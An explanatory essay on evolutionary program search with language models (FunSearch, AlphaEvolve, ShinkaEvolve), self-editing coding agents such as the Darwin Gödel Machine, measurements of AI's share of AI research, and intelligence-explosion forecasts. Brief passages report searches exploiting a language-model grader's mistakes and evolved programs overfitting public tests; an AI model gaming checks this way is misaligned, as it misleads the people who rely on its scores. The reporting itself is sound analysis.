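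Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues introduced FunSearch in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. To search for large cap sets, which are sets of points with no three in a line, they had a language model write a short function that gives every point a priority, rather than list the points itself. A fixed program written by people went through the points in order of priority and kept each one that did not complete a line. The function's score was the number of points kept. FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points.

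The model often writes programs that are wrong or don't run, but this does little harm because the computer checks every collection exactly. People still had to design the fixed program, and designing it well was crucial. FunSearch could change only one function of 10 to 20 lines, and it gained nothing from a larger language model. AlphaEvolve can change files with hundreds of lines, and it works better with better models. It therefore benefits indirectly from progress in hardware, since more computation produces better language models.

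### Forty-eight multiplications instead of 49

The usual way to multiply two 4 by 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 by 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Treating a 4 by 4 matrix as a 2 by 2 matrix of blocks and using his method twice takes 7 × 7, or 49. For the next 56 years, nobody found a method with fewer multiplications that worked for ordinary numbers and could, like Strassen's, be applied repeatedly to the blocks of a larger matrix. Other methods took fewer than 49, but they couldn't be applied to blocks in this way. AlphaEvolve found one that can, with 48 multiplications, for matrices of complex numbers.

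AlphaEvolve found the new method by evolving a program that searched for it. Each method of this kind corresponds to a way of splitting a certain three-dimensional table of numbers into simple pieces, with one multiplication per piece. The first program in the population looked for such splits by gradient descent. The language model improved it over 15 mutations, which added, among other things, noise to help the search explore and a penalty that pushed the numbers in the pieces towards whole or half values, so that rounding them would give an exact answer.

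The fitness function measured the smallest number of pieces a program found and how many of its random starts reached that number. An edit that made success more frequent therefore raised the program's score, even if it set no record.

The saving grows with the size of the matrix. Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices by dividing them into 4 by 4 blocks six times over would take 48^6 multiplications instead of 49^6, about 12 per cent fewer. The actual gain would be smaller, because these methods need many extra additions. Matrices of real numbers would probably not benefit at any practical size, since the method uses complex multiplications, each of which takes at least three real ones. AlphaEvolve also improved the record for 13 other matrix sizes, by one to three multiplications each.

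### What the savings at Google amount to

Google's scheduling system, Borg, assigns computing jobs to machines. If jobs use up a machine's memory, its remaining processor capacity is stranded, because no further job fits. AlphaEvolve evolved a new formula for ranking the machines that could take a job. Let *c* be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and *m* the share of its free memory. The machine's score is

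−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

and the highest score wins. A machine on which the job would use half of each resource scores −3. One on which it would use 90 per cent of the processor and 10 per cent of the memory scores about −10, so Borg avoids such lopsided fits.

Google developed the formula in a simulator that replayed past workloads, tested it on more recent ones, and then introduced it in all its data centres. On average it recovers 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources. On $100 billion of computers, that would be worth $700 million. But Epoch AI estimates that AI chips' performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.49 a year, and at that rate it rises 0.7 per cent in about six days.

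In a second search, AlphaEvolve sped up the training of Google's Gemini models. Matrix multiplication on a chip goes faster if the program divides the matrices into tiles that suit the chip's memory, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices. AlphaEvolve evolved a rule for choosing the tile size using half of the shapes that Google's engineers had worked with, and the rule was tested on the other half. The search took days instead of the months that engineers had needed. The multiplication routine, or kernel, ran 23 per cent faster on average with the new rule than with the experts' rule, and Gemini's training time fell by 1 per cent. These figures imply that the kernel had taken up only about 5 per cent of training time.

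At Ho and colleagues' halving time of 8.4 months, the computation needed to train a language model falls by 1 per cent in less than four days. Halving it takes 69 successive savings of 1 per cent, so a search like this one would have to succeed about every four days just to match that pace. If training efficiency improves tenfold a year, as Anson Ho guessed in 2026, a 1 per cent saving equals about a day and a half of progress.

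Strictly speaking, the new rule doesn't contribute to that halving time, which is based on FLOP counts. The kernel does the same arithmetic as before but wastes less of the chip's time, as in Schardl's matrix program. This is still a gain, and it is unusually well documented because Google measured it on real training runs.

AlphaEvolve also sped up an attention kernel by 32 per cent on a model that Google runs at large scale. It removed some unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit designed for Google's own AI chips. The design software that later processes such circuits found the same improvement independently, which makes that result less impressive.

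### From 67 mathematical problems to paying customers

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75 per cent of them and beat it on about 20 per cent. Most of the improvements were small. In 11 dimensions, for instance, mathematicians knew how to arrange 592 equal spheres so that they all touch a central one without overlapping, and AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593.

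For many of these problems, AlphaEvolve again evolved search programs instead of answers. Each program had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve the best answer found so far. The final answers often came from a series of programs, with early ones making large improvements to a poor starting answer and later ones making fine adjustments.

The mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao had suggested most of the problems and advised on how to state them. With Bogdan Georgiev and Adam Zsolt Wagner, they then tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). According to *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), AlphaEvolve rediscovered most of the best known constructions and improved several. One improvement was on the finite field Kakeya problem, which is to determine how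 small a set can be if it contains a line in every direction. The four mathematicians found that a better formulation, or a hint about a relevant theorem, could determine whether AlphaEvolve improved a record or got stuck, and they did not consider it a general-purpose solver of mathematical problems.

Tao has described the practical benefit in Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update from May 2026. Mathematicians can now quickly test a conjectured inequality for counterexamples, or see what the extreme cases look like, and then look for a proof themselves. The update also lists results from other fields:

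| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Correcting errors in DNA sequencing | 30 per cent fewer errors in detecting variants |
| Finding workable settings for an electricity grid | a neural network succeeded in over 88 per cent of cases, up from 14 |
| Circuits for Google's quantum processor | errors 10 times lower |
| Google's Spanner database | 20 per cent less extra writing to storage |
| Warehouse routes at FM Logistic | 10.4 per cent more efficient |
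| Training one of Klarna's largest models | twice as fast |

Klarna, a payments company, doubled its model's training speed with AlphaEvolve, a far larger gain than Google got on Gemini. That equals over eight months of progress at Ho and colleagues' rate. Klarna probably gained more because its model had more waste to remove, while Google's engineers had already spent years tuning Gemini's training. If so, gains as large as Klarna's show how far ordinary software is behind the best current practice, and they will not recur once a program has caught up.

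In July 2026 Google began selling AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers (Mitchell, 2026, *Google Cloud makes AlphaEvolve generally available*). By November, Google DeepMind was combining teams of AI agents with formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program is correct. Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush (2026) applied this combination to quantum algorithms for modelling fusion energy, chemistry and enzymes in *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification*.

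### Open versions and what they cost

Google has not published AlphaEvolve's code, but other developers have built similar systems that anyone can use. The best known are OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, the latter from the Japanese company Sakana AI. A common test is to fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. AlphaEvolve raised the record from 2.6340 to 2.6359. ShinkaEvolve then reached 2.6360 in a run of 150 generations that cost about $12.

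*CodeEvolve* (2025) introduces a third open system. The system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine test problems. With equal budgets, it beat OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six. These scores come from a few standard problems whose best known answers are now public, so a new system's developers know what to aim for.

Such rankings usually compare complete systems, so they don't show whether a better result came from evolution, a better language model, a larger budget or more helpful instructions.

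### Does evolution do the work?

Novikov and colleagues tested this by switching off one part of AlphaEvolve at a time. In a version without evolution, the language model always received the same initial program. With the same computation, this version did clearly worse at matrix multiplication and arranging spheres. So did versions without background information in the prompt. A version with only a small language model also did worse at matrix multiplication.

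The test shows that building on earlier programs helps, which is unsurprising because the matrix result needed 15 successive mutations. But a system can build on earlier programs without islands, MAP-Elites or any preference for high scores.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods. The first samples many programs independently from a language model and keeps the best. The second generates a batch of programs, then prompts the model with a random selection of those that ran without errors to generate another batch. Programs can inherit from earlier ones, but there is no selection by score until the best program is picked at the end.

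They gave each method $20 to spend on each of nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, with the same instructions and the same family of language models. The independent attempts matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and the successive batches did so on six. The table shows six of the nine problems, with the earlier records that Novikov and colleagues list.

| Problem | Better if | Record before AlphaEvolve | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve, $20 | Independent attempts, $20 | Successive batches, $20 |
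|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3523 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Circles in a square | higher | 2.6340 | 2.6359 | 2.6360 | 2.632 | 2.6359 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.8892 | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.5098 | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.1446 | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
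| Spheres touching a sphere, 11 dimensions | higher | 592 | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

Gideoni and colleagues conclude that most of the machinery in these systems is redundant, but the table supports a narrower conclusion. On the last three problems, none of the $20 searches reached even the record from before AlphaEvolve, so a tie between the methods there is little evidence about how to break a record. On the second autocorrelation inequality, ShinkaEvolve broke the old record and neither simple method did. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert advice, and evolution may matter more in long searches. The experiment also ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, because running all three methods cost over $70 each time.

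The simple methods also did well outside mathematics. On ten programming contest problems, where each method could write 50 programs, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. In machine learning competitions with a 24-hour limit, successive batches beat AIDE, which was designed for such competitions, in six out of ten. Gideoni and colleagues also cite later research on finding mathematical proofs, which spent hundreds of dollars per experiment and found a very simple form of code evolution competitive with AlphaEvolve.

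Selection may contribute less here than in genetic programming because the language model's proposals start out much better. Stimpson's experiments suggested that selection helps little where working programs are common, and a good language model makes them common on many more problems.

### What people contribute

Gideoni and colleagues found that the advice in the prompt was one of two things that mattered more than the choice of search method. ShinkaEvolve's standard instructions for packing circles state the best known result, suggest putting larger circles near the centre, and name a suitable software library. The system reached its published record in all three runs with these hints, but in only one of three without them.

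The way people stated the problem also affected the results. For the uncertainty inequality, AlphaEvolve and all three $20 searches lowered the record from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions, and every method they tested reached 0.3482. Rewriting the problem improved the record about 20 times as much as the original search had. In existing systems, experts write the problem statement and the search can't change it.

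*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) traces how programs changed during 121 runs of 100 steps each. The runs used OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and two other systems on six mathematical and ten programming problems. The winning program was typically only four to six generations removed from the initial one, so most of each run went into branches that did not produce it. About 30 per cent of the lines of code that the language models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same branch. Random mutation also wastes effort, but one might have expected a language model to avoid this repetition.

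The most common edit only adjusted numbers in the program, such as a step size. Edits that added an outside library, made the program more efficient or changed its structure were more likely to raise the score, but the models made them less often. To see how much adjusting numbers could improve a program, Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and tuned their numbers with a standard statistical method, using only 24 tests per program. On 13 of 15 programs, this did at least as well as the rest of the evolutionary run. For one geometry problem, evolution finished with a score of 0.521, while tuning an intermediate program gave 0.886.

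Evolution is still useful, because the tuned programs already contained whatever structure it had found by then. The result suggests that it would take less compute to have a language model find the structure and an ordinary optimizer set the numbers.

Pelleriti and colleagues also returned to 36 points where a run had found a new best program, and gave a language model the same prompt ten more times at each. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but the new programs typically scored about three-quarters as high as the original. The improvement was therefore partly repeatable and partly luck, and more attempts from the same point might have worked as well as further generations.

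### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's mathematics release of October 2026 did not use an evolving population. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so it solved or made progress on roughly 9 per cent of them. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *New Math from OpenAI* that most of the problems took only one prompt.

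Two months earlier, an internal version of OpenAI's Astra model had produced ten results in mathematics and computer science, including a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the token cost for all ten at roughly $2,000. That is about $200 per result, ten times what Gideoni and colleagues spent on each search for a slightly better number. The problems were much harder, and most had no numerical score that a search could improve step by step.

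Reasoning models try out and abandon many ideas before they answer a single prompt, so some of the variation and selection that AlphaEvolve performs between prompts can take place within one reply. As models improve, an outer loop of evolution may add less. The comparison with OpenAI's model isn't controlled, though, because that model was much more capable than the Gemini 2.0 models behind AlphaEvolve's first results. Nobody has published a test at this level of difficulty that runs the same model on the same problems with and without evolution.

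The release also shows why the method of checking results matters. A day after posting the manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. AlphaEvolve can't make that kind of mistake with a cap set or a sphere arrangement, because the computer checks the object itself. For proofs, the closest equivalent is a proof assistant such as Lean, which checks every step. The model wrote Lean proofs for all ten of the August results, but the Xena Project counted computer-checkable proofs for only about 45 per cent of the October papers.

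### Problems that a machine can score

AlphaEvolve needs a fitness function that ranks imperfect candidates, rather than only marking them right or wrong, so that the search can build on the better ones. An arrangement of 580 spheres is better than one of 570, but half a proof has no obvious score. Novikov and colleagues add that the method can't handle tasks that require manual experiments. They also let a language model grade qualities that are hard to define, such as a program's simplicity, but the search can then exploit the grader's mistakes.

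Even a numerical score can mislead. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored the programs that did best on the contest problems' public tests, this time using hidden tests. Like GenProg, two of the four systems had overfitted, in their case on at least 30 per cent of the problems. On one problem, OpenEvolve's program gained 1,606 rating points on the hidden tests, while ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610 even though its public score had gone up.

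Writing a good fitness function can take longer than the search. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, experts spent many months discovering constraints they had not thought to state and adjusting the scores until the system produced valid solutions. Brooks called this part of programming the essence. A language model removes much of the labour of writing and trying out candidates, but it doesn't supply the test for general intelligence that the Extropians' plan lacked.

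## AI agents that improve AI software

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve mostly improve programs unrelated to AI, although AlphaEvolve also slightly shortened Gemini's training time. An obvious next step is an AI program that edits its own code, so that each improvement might help it find the next one.

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine", a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice. For example, nobody can prove that a new search tool will help a programming assistant, because that depends on the language model and the task. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) kept the self-editing but tested changes instead of proving that they would help.

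### An archive of agents that edit themselves

The programs that evolve are coding agents. A coding agent consists of a language model and ordinary code that gives the model instructions and tools. Zhang and colleagues began with one deliberately simple agent, which could run commands and view or overwrite files, but only whole files at a time. Their system then repeats these steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
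2. A second language model reads the record of one of the parent's failed attempts at a programming task and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent writes that improvement into a copy of its own code.
4. The computer tests the new agent on 10 tasks, then on 50 more if it can still edit code. The most promising agents get another 140.
5. Every agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

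An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to *s*/(1 + *n*), where *n* is the number of working offspring it already has, *s* is 1/(1 + e^(−10(*a* − 0.5))), and *a* is the share of its tasks it solves. If neither has offspring, an agent that solves half its tasks is about ten times as likely to be chosen as one that solves a fifth. Once the better agent has nine working offspring, the two are about equally likely to be chosen if the other still has none, so the search spreads to other branches.

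Over 80 iterations, each producing one new agent, the best score on SWE-bench rose from 20 to 50 per cent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, the best score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Some changes improved the agent's tools, for example by letting it view selected lines of a file and replace a short passage instead of the whole file. Others changed how the agent worked, so that it made several attempts at a task and had a language model choose among them.

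Zhang and colleagues also ran two reduced versions of the system. In one, the original simple agent made all the modifications, so improved agents never edited themselves. Its scores rose early and then levelled off. The other had no archive and always modified the latest working agent, so one bad change made later progress harder. In the full system, two ancestors of the best agent scored worse than their own parents, but the archive kept them available for further modification.

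These comparisons favour self-editing and the archive, but they would be more convincing if the budgets had been equal. The full run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while each reduced version cost about $10,000. The full run cost more partly because better agents tend to cost more to run. Testing one agent on 60 tasks cost around $350, so most of the money was probably spent on evaluating fitness. Making several attempts per task also uses more computation than making one, so some of the gain in score is not algorithmic progress.

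### The part that stayed fixed

Evolution improved only the code around the language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which never changed. When Zhang and colleagues gave the original agent a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 19 per cent of the tasks, no more than before. The evolved agent solved 59.5 per cent with the same newer model. The original agent's crude file editor had apparently kept both models from solving many tasks they were capable of solving.

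This also suggests that the gains were not specific to one model. Transfer between benchmarks was less even. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, close to the score of the agent evolved on Polyglot, but that agent scored only 24.5 per cent on SWE-bench. The search had selected agents using the first 60 SWE-bench tasks, which all came from two software projects, so the 50 per cent score may somewhat overstate the agent's ability.

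The final agent performed about as well as the best human-designed open system that the benchmark's maintainers had checked, but worse than the best commercial ones. Zhang and colleagues would like future versions to rewrite the training program and so improve the model too, but that would make each test far more expensive. Scoring a change to the file editor costs a few hundred dollars, while scoring a change to the training method requires training a model, and a large one if the improvement depends on scale.

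People also wrote the rules for choosing parents and the instructions for diagnosing failures, and the agents could not change either. Some later systems loosen such limits. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by all its descendants, since a mediocre agent may produce excellent ones. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a problem, with no separate period of evolution beforehand. Hyperagents can even edit the procedure that makes the modifications, and *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that they produced gains in several fields.

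### Measuring AI's share of AI research

AI now does much of the work at leading laboratories without evolving a population of programs. An engineer gives a coding agent a task and reviews the result. Several organizations have tried to measure how much this helps, but they measure very different things.

The simplest measure is the amount of code. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude had written over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September, and that engineers had contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. An earlier Anthropic post, *When AI builds itself*, reports an eightfold increase in lines of code per engineer for the second quarter, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. This measure is close to what Brooks meant by software progress, which was the output of programmers,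 but he would have objected to counting lines, because a program can have ten times as many and do nothing more.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* counts tasks instead. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 research and development tasks from its internal July 2026 records and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was on a scale proposed by Epoch AI. By August, Claude led about 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude did none of the measured work entirely alone.

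The share of tasks done by AI does not directly measure how much it speeds up progress. If AI did 26 per cent of the work in no time and the rest went no faster, output would rise by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.26), or 1.35. The true effect could be larger, because Claude led or collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work, or smaller, if the tasks it led were less important. The model also rated its own contribution, so these figures may be unreliable.

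Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that the share of working days on which contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, merged code requiring very high effort rose from about 2 per cent in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8 per cent a year later. This measure is better than counting lines of code because it is meant to account for difficulty, and it comes from outside OpenAI. But Codex is a tool for programmers, and faster work on it does not necessarily mean faster discovery of better ways to train models.

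### Two years of progress in one

The broadest measure comes from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Its staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, until the end of October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

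The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that puts scores from many benchmarks on one scale. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. With all developers' models included, the factor was 1.4. To explain that gap, METR suggested that the index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

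METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that redaction, however, and took no payment for the work.

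The index measures what models can do, so it combines the effects of more computation and better software. If training compute grows fivefold a year and training efficiency tenfold, as Epoch AI estimates, the combined effect equals a 50-fold increase in computation each year. Making two years of such progress in one year would take a 2,500-fold increase, so if compute still grew only fivefold, efficiency would have to grow 500-fold. If efficiency had previously grown threefold a year, it would now have to grow 45-fold. It is hard to believe that the computation needed for a fixed task could fall by either amount in a year. Some of the gain may come from training aimed at the kinds of problem in the index, which have clear answers and are easier to practise on than open-ended work.

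### When better software supplies more researchers

If AI systems come to do all of the research, more efficient software would let the same chips run more AI researchers, who could then make the software even more efficient. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson published this argument with Forethought in March 2025.

Whether the loop speeds up or dies away depends on how quickly ideas become harder to find. Let *E* be all the research effort spent so far and *A* the efficiency of the software. In a simple version of the model,

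*A* = *E*^*r*

so each doubling of effort doubles efficiency *r* times. If the number of AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips is proportional to *A*, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. When *r* is above 1, each doubling of research effort more than doubles efficiency, and the doublings come faster and faster. When *r* is below 1, they slow down.

The table shows what this implies for a thousandfold gain, or ten doublings, if the first doubling takes six months.

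| *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 27 years |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3.1 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.7 years |

To estimate *r*, Eth and Davidson compared the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research effort, which they measured by the number of researchers. They estimated that efficiency doubled about every six months, a compromise between eight months for training models and about four months based on the price of running them. If effort doubled every nine months, for example, *r* would be 1.5. They concluded that efficiency had probably grown faster than effort, which would put *r* above 1. They thought this estimate might be too cautious because it leaves out new abilities that aren't measured as savings in computation, such as ChatGPT's ability to hold a useful conversation.

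The philosopher David Thorstad is unconvinced by the case for an intelligence explosion. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper, he thinks innovations tend to become harder to find, and that such an extraordinary claim needs much stronger evidence than anyone has offered. The first point does not refute the model, since *r* already reflects how much harder ideas became to find in the past, but it would matter if the difficulty grew faster in future. The second point is stronger, because estimates of efficiency growth range from twofold to 50-fold a year, so *r* is uncertain too. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill wrote for Epoch AI in November 2025 that the debate rested on shakier data than most people realized, and that experiments were the best way to improve the data.

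### Experiments need chips too

A laboratory with a million AI researchers and no spare chips could test very few of their ideas. Ajeya Cotra, who made the 10^41 FLOP estimate for repeating evolution, shows how much this might matter in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She uses a formula in which the speed of research is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and computing power for experiments. Under this formula, doubling labour alone makes research only 1.41 times as fast.

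Cotra applied this to METR's result. If capabilities improve twice as fast but training compute does not grow faster, the methods that save computation must improve roughly two to three times as fast. By the square-root rule, that takes four to nine times as much labour. Researchers also use up easy ideas sooner when they work faster, which raises her estimate to about ten times as much. Anthropic's staff informally reported that AI was making them about 12 times as productive. The agreement is suggestive, but people are poor judges of their own speed, and Cotra says a much higher or lower figure is plausible.

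Under the same rule, acceleration requires *r* to be above 2 instead of 1 if better software increases the number of AI researchers but not the number of experiments they can run. The rule also casts doubt on estimates of *r* based on headcount, because laboratories gained chips as well as staff in the past, and some of the progress attributed to the staff came from the chips.

Eth and Davidson reply that better software also lets a laboratory run more experiments. If a method halves the computation needed to train a test model, the laboratory can run twice as many tests on the same chips. Both inputs then grow with efficiency, and *r* only has to be above 1. This seems right for small experiments. But a laboratory with a fixed number of chips can't run more experiments at the size of its largest model, however efficient that model becomes, and the value of some of the best inventions only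 becomes clear at that size.

They give a similar answer to the objection that training each new model takes months. Greater efficiency can shorten a training run, so later generations could arrive more quickly. But the laboratory would have to use some of its efficiency gains to finish sooner, leaving less for improving the model.

### How many researchers can work at once

Even with plenty of chips, a million researchers may not all be able to work in parallel. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that the usual models assume adding researchers always speeds up progress, however many there are already. In his example, no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because someone has to find, make and test one improvement before starting on the next.

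Trammell sees two limits in AI research. The first is that some experiments can't start until others have produced results, and training itself is a long sequence of steps. The second is that researchers have to avoid duplicating work, learn from one another and fit their results together. The Darwin Gödel Machine faced the first limit on a small scale. It made two agents at a time. A larger budget could have paid for more branches, but each agent in a successful line could still be made only after its parent.

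Better tools, such as Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project, can raise these limits. The outcome then depends on how fast such tools improve. If they keep up with the number of AI researchers, Eth and Davidson's conclusion stands. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than the technology as a whole, progress still accelerates, but less sharply. If they improve even more slowly, automation may produce a faster but steady rate of growth. In Trammell's model too, an *r* below 1 rules out an explosion on fixed inputs, but an *r* above 1 no longer guarantees one.

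Trammell himself gives several reasons why the limits might not take effect soon. New AI agents can start with everything existing agents have learned, and they can share code and results without years of training. They may become more intelligent as well as more numerous. They also won't leave to found competing companies. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

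Cotra offers another reason. She describes a tenfold gain in labour as each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. This is worth much more than ten times the staff, because faster thinking shortens the steps that have to happen in order, which extra workers don't do. Faster thinking can't shorten the experiments, though.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is evidence against a near-term limit, but weak evidence about laboratories with a thousand times as many AI researchers. Trammell proposes a direct test that would give teams of different sizes a fixed time to make a small language model train faster. The results would show when extra agents begin to repeat one another's work.

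### Forecasts after METR's assessment

Five days after METR published its assessment, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, brought its forecasts forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They define this as the point where a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up AI. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent.

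Three months before the new forecast, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's forecasts had barely changed. Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expected the superhuman researcher soonest, gave even odds at the time that it would arrive before 2029. The new forecast draws on several calculations.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Existing model, keeping only runs that match METR's acceleration | February 2027 |
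| Straight-line trend in AI's skill at choosing research directions | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in research speed-up per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in the share of Anthropic's research that AI leads | late 2027 |
| Trend in the speed-up that staff report | mid-2028 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of these methods start from METR's estimate or Anthropic's own figures. If those are too high, the methods that use them will all err in the same direction. Lifland and colleagues took METR's report to mean that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive earlier forecast had given that result a less than 4 per cent chance. They were not sure why their model had missed it, and the same model produced the earliest date in the table. Its forecast moved later when the much smaller acceleration estimated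 for May 2026 was added as a second condition.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who also expects rapid progress, thinks people changed their forecasts too much in response to METR, which he says mostly confirmed what the companies had been saying for months. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, and says he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also warns that when growth is speeding up, a small error in the estimated rate of acceleration can move the predicted date a long way.
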